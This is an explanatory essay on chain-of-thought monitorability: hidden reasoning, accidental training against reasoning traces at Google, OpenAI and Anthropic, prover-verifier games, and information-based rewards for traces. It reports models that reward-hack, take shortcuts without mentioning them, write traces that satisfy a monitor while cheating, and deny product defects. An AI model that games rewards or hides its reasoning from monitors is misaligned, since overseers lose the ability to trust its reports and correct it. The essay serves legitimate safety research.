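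A model's architecture limits how many consecutive steps it can take without writing them down. A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers more than once before it produces a token, so it can take more unwritten steps in a row. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used this design and that some or all of its reasoning could become invisible. Pachocki answered that the depth of computation in current leading models, including Astra, is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

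The technical writer Sebastian Raschka doubts that the loops caused Astra's shorter traces. In an essay translated in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write less. OpenAI found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, which makes the worry about loops reasonable in general, but Raschka could still be right about Astra. Readers can't tell from a trace's length whether the model took fewer steps or wrote fewer of them down.

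Developers have some choice in how easy a model is to monitor. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI work in which a smaller model with a long reasoning trace sometimes matched a more powerful model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing power, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

Unwritten reasoning can be sound. Estimating a sum and determining its last digit is a good way to add, and a reliabilist could say that a model which does this well has grounds for its answers. But a reader who sees only "95" has no premises or steps to examine. They can check the answer some other way or rely on the model's record with similar questions.

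Anyone can check a maze solution by following the path to see whether it hits a wall, but the model's trace is a less certain guide to whether the solution is right. After reinforcement learning, the Wilson model trained on swapped traces solved 99.5% of new Wilson mazes and 0.4% of mazes with scattered walls. Its traces were invalid for both kinds of maze, so a reader could not have used them to decide which answers to trust.

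## Rewarding the reasoning text without rewarding its appearance

Since a trace can leave out what influenced an answer, a developer might want to reward the trace as well as the answer. Training can raise that reward by changing how the model reasons, or by changing what it writes in the trace while its reasoning stays the same. Only the first gives the model's answers better grounds, and how likely the second is depends on what the reward measures.

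| What the reward measures | Example | How a model could score well without reasoning better |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of the steps | Ding and colleagues' penalty for flawed positives | Leave out a weak step, if the checker doesn't notice the gap |
| Information about the answer | The scores for dependence and sufficiency that Yu and colleagues added to the reward | Reason clearly towards a wrong answer, or state the answer early |
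| Absence of disapproved content | A penalty for mentioning a shortcut | Take the shortcut without mentioning it |

### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, alongside its model Gemini 4 Argon, Google published evidence from a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

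Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61% during training. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

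If the signs of hacking are proportional to the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end. Silent shortcuts rose from 112 to about 459, while openly discussed ones fell only from 888 to about 801. Under this assumption, most of the 61% drop came from the model writing less about each shortcut, and anyone who read only the traces would have thought that the penalty was working.

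In a comparable run where the reward no longer had access to the trace, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, though the evidence comes from small runs that weren't part of training any production model.

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in a share $h$ of its rollouts and mentions it in a share $m$ of those. Each shortcut earns extra reward $g$, and each mention costs $c$. The average contribution of shortcuts to the reward is

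$$h(g - mc).$$

While $mc$ is greater than $g$, training lowers both the shortcut rate $h$ and the mention rate $m$. Once $m$ falls below $g/c$, shortcuts raise the average reward again, so training pushes $h$ back up while $m$ keeps falling. If a shortcut earns 1 and mentioning it loses 2, $h$ starts rising once the model mentions fewer than half of its shortcuts.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) saw a similar reversal in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They rewarded a small model for passing programming tests and for satisfying a monitor that read its traces. The model cheated less for about the first 400 steps, then learned to write traces that satisfied the monitor and went back to cheating.

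Google's result is weaker evidence about rewards for valid steps. A model can drop a sentence admitting to a shortcut without leaving a gap in its argument. If it drops a necessary step, a good checker will object, as Zheng and colleagues' annotators did when a solution lacked a needed justification. A checker that looks only for false statements would miss the omission. If "there are 2 days in a day" were deleted from the face-mask response, the remaining arithmetic would be correct, but the model would have no better reason to multiply by two.

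### OpenAI's accidental grading

OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that some of its grader models in reinforcement learning had been able to read the reasoning traces of the models being trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft of OpenAI's account, reports in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI found the problem after building a system to detect it, and concluded that the effect was unlikely to be large.

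The affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no easily measured difference in the rewards when a grader could see the trace. It also measured how much the model's traces help a monitor, using a score from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), and the score stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score was again unaffected, but it didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

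This doesn't contradict Google's result. In Google's run, a penalty acted directly on the reasoning text, whereas OpenAI's graders may have mostly ignored it.

Redwood Research says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would have had about deploying the models. Its remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader penalized it only in those cases, the penalty would apply to 15 rollouts in a million (the review's figure is ten times too high). The training runs are so large that this might still remove the mentions, while a general score would barely change. Redwood Research put the chance that training had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%.

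Anthropic made the same mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that one error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function and went unnoticed throughout the training of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

### Convincing a weaker checker

Other researchers have rewarded the reasoning text on purpose. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model on grade-school arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. The model solved problems several ways in one response, and its text later became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

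The alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution's answer is right. The prover then trains to convince the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. In the next round, the verifier's training data includes both kinds of solution. The sneaky role is meant to expose the verifier's mistakes, which a prover rewarded only for persuasion would learn to exploit.

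In the version that worked best, let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch. The helpful prover's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer is right} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A correct solution that the verifier rates below average gets −1, which is lower than the −0.8 given to a wrong solution that scores 0.8 above average. The model therefore loses reward for correct answers that it can't explain to a weak verifier, which may be one reason the method reduces accuracy. By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's. The prover solved many more problems than the original model but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call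 the "legibility tax".

The verifiers also became harder to fool. In separate attacks on a verifier 100 times smaller than the prover, after the first round, no sneaky model succeeded within 8,000 training steps. But training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

The game rewards solutions that a checker can judge, so the reward depends more on what the reader can follow than on the model's own reasons. The verifier's labels come from final answers, so the face-mask response would count as a good solution. Kirchner and colleagues also say that legibility, in their sense, doesn't depend on how the prover arrived at its solution.

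*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the job between two models. The first solves the problem and is never trained for clarity. The second, the translator, turns that solution into a form that a verifier can check, and must keep the same answer. The paper calls a translation faithful if the answers match, which is a much weaker condition than reporting what produced the answer. The translated argument could be valid and give a reader good grounds for the answer, but it can't have been the solver's reason because it was written after the solver had finished.

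### Rewarding traces that predict the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues propose a reward that needs neither an answer key nor a monitor. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a question $X$, a trace $Z$ and the output $O$ that follows it,

$$I(O; Z \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(O \mid X, Z)}{\pi(O \mid X)}\right],$$

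where $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and rollouts. If a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and its trace always settles which, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the output is equally likely after any trace, it is 0.

To estimate this, the researchers have the model write $n$ rollouts for each question, as GRPO does anyway. They then compare $p_i$, the probability of an output $o_i$ after its own trace, with $\bar p_i$, the average of its probabilities after each trace in the group:

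$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{p_i}{\bar p_i}.$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. Pasting in other traces tests whether the output depends on the trace. A trace gets no reward if the model would have written the same output after any of the others.

The reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Suppose four rollouts on the face-mask problem each end in a single-token answer. Three traces lead to 12, the correct answer, and one leads to 6. Each trace gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 and the other answer 0.1. The average probability of 12 across the four traces is 0.7, so each correct rollout gets a reward of $\log_2(0.9/0.7) \approx 0.36$ bits. The average probability of 6 is 0.3, so the wrong rollout gets $\log_2(0.9/0.3) \approx 1.58$ bits, more than four times as much. If all four traces had led to 12 with the same probability, every reward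 would be 0, even if the model had needed the reasoning each time.

#### Adding it to ordinary training

In their first paper, the researchers combined a capped version of this reward with a reward for the task and one for satisfying a monitor. They built three tasks with loopholes. The programming task required passing only two visible tests. In the mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number. The third task was to translate theorems into Lean, and any statement that compiled earned full marks, even an empty one.

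On the mathematics and Lean tasks, traces became misleading even when the task reward was the only reward. The model wrote what looked like genuine reasoning, then used its output to exploit the loophole. Rewarding it for satisfying the monitor made the traces more misleading. With the information reward added, the mathematics model never exploited the loophole, the programming model learned to cheat but later stopped, and the Lean model cheated less but didn't stop.

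A judging model also rated the traces from 0 to 4 for legibility (how easily a person could follow them) and coverage (how much of the reasoning behind the output they contained).

| Reward | Legibility, Lean | Coverage, Lean | Legibility, programming | Coverage, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 4.00 | 0.98 | 4.00 | 0.81 |
| Task and monitor | 4.00 | 0.97 | 4.00 | 1.67 |
| Task, monitor and information | 4.00 | 2.47 | 3.99 | 2.60 |

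The legibility scores hardly vary, so rewarding readable text would have changed little here. A trace can be perfectly readable and still leave out most of what a reader needs.

Copying the answer into the trace is an obvious way to make the output predictable. When the researchers told gpt-oss-120b that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of traces containing the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. They found little effect on the measured information, and their judge classified only about 1% of rollouts as deliberate gaming. The 1% figure is less reassuring than the small effect on information, because the judge looked for signs of intent, and a model can repeat its answer without explaining why.

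#### Repairing traces afterwards

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, turn the reward into a training stage of its own, with no reward for correct answers. They maximise

$$\operatorname{LCVaR}_{\alpha}(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{D}_{\chi^2}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \epsilon.$$

The first part is the average reward of the least informative traces, here the lowest 75%, so that the model can't succeed by improving traces that were already informative. The second part limits how much the outputs of the trained model $\pi_\theta$ can differ from those of the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ given the same question and trace. Without that limit, the model could earn reward by giving phrases new meanings that no outside reader would know.

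The researchers distinguish two ways traces can improve. In "revelation", the model behaves as before but describes its behavior more openly in the trace. In "replacement", it reasons differently and so behaves differently. They tested the method on a coding model that earlier training had taught to cheat and hide the cheating.

| Programming model | Cheating programs | Correct programs | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
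|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward, no limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward with limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit in place, the share of all programs containing cheating that the monitor missed fell from about 85% to about 17%. The model cheated less and the monitor caught more of the cheating that remained, and both changes seem to have contributed to the drop. The researchers also swapped traces between the old and new models. They found that the rise in correct programs came mainly from new traces that would have led the old model to write correct code too. So the written reasoning affected the output, and the method did more than improve the model's account of what it was doing.

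Without the limit, the model cheated least but wrote far fewer correct programs, so an informative trace can still lead to a program that doesn't work. About 69% of its programs were neither correct nor successful cheats, and presumably failed even the visible tests.

In another test, gpt-oss-120b played a customer-support agent that had learned to deny product defects. Denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. The method also partly repaired reasoning traces that an earlier reward for brevity had damaged. On a set of science questions, it restored 56.3% of the lost quality, as scored by a judging model, and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length.

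The evidence that models came to rely more on their traces is weaker. For the shortened model, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the answer rose from 37.4% to 41.9% on the same science questions. But the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, and the traces had become longer, so each had more chances to contain such a passage.

### Whether to leave traces unrewarded

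Many developers think it safest to keep reasoning traces out of the reward. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says that it avoids training against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, and it urges the rest of the industry to preserve transparent reasoning. Traces are worth protecting because they give monitors an advantage, which OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) also found when looking for reward hacking.

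Another reason for restraint is that the damage is hard to see, because a model's traces look better than before once they leave something out. Redwood Research adds that developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of old ones, so a new model could learn bad behavior from an older one whose traces nobody knew were unreliable.

Anwar and colleagues reply that training always puts some pressure on the trace. Rewards for brevity remove detail, and in their mathematics and Lean tasks a reward on the output alone made traces misleading. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, reaches a related conclusion by analysing incentives. If the reward for breaking a rule exceeds the expected penalty, training can favour reasoning that explains the rule away, even though nobody grades the reasoning. This suggests that better monitoring won't solve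 the problem while training keeps rewarding undetected violations, but it doesn't support rewarding traces.

Redwood Research also thinks it would be a mistake to focus on keeping reasoning traces out of the reward, because training on outputs and imitating older models may do more harm than a small amount of accidental grading.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because the information reward doesn't break Google's rule. It involves no monitor and penalises no particular content, so a model can't earn it simply by avoiding certain words. We don't yet know whether it stays safe with stronger models and longer training. Most of Anwar and colleagues' evidence comes from models that researchers had deliberately spoiled, and they say that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its traces. They also haven't tested whether the gains last through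 later training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor.

A developer who mainly wants checkable arguments has a more cautious option. Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the chain of thought from the proof of correctness. The developer could then reward the validity of a solution written for the reader and leave the chain of thought unrewarded. This provides less evidence about the model's own reasons, since the solution may differ from the reasoning that led to it, and rewarding the solution can still change the chain of thought.

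Either way, someone has to measure the model's behaviour without relying on what it writes about itself. Google could count the shortcuts its model didn't mention only because it could recognise shortcuts in the solutions. Where errors in the output are harder to recognise, a developer can run the hint test before and after training and compare the results.
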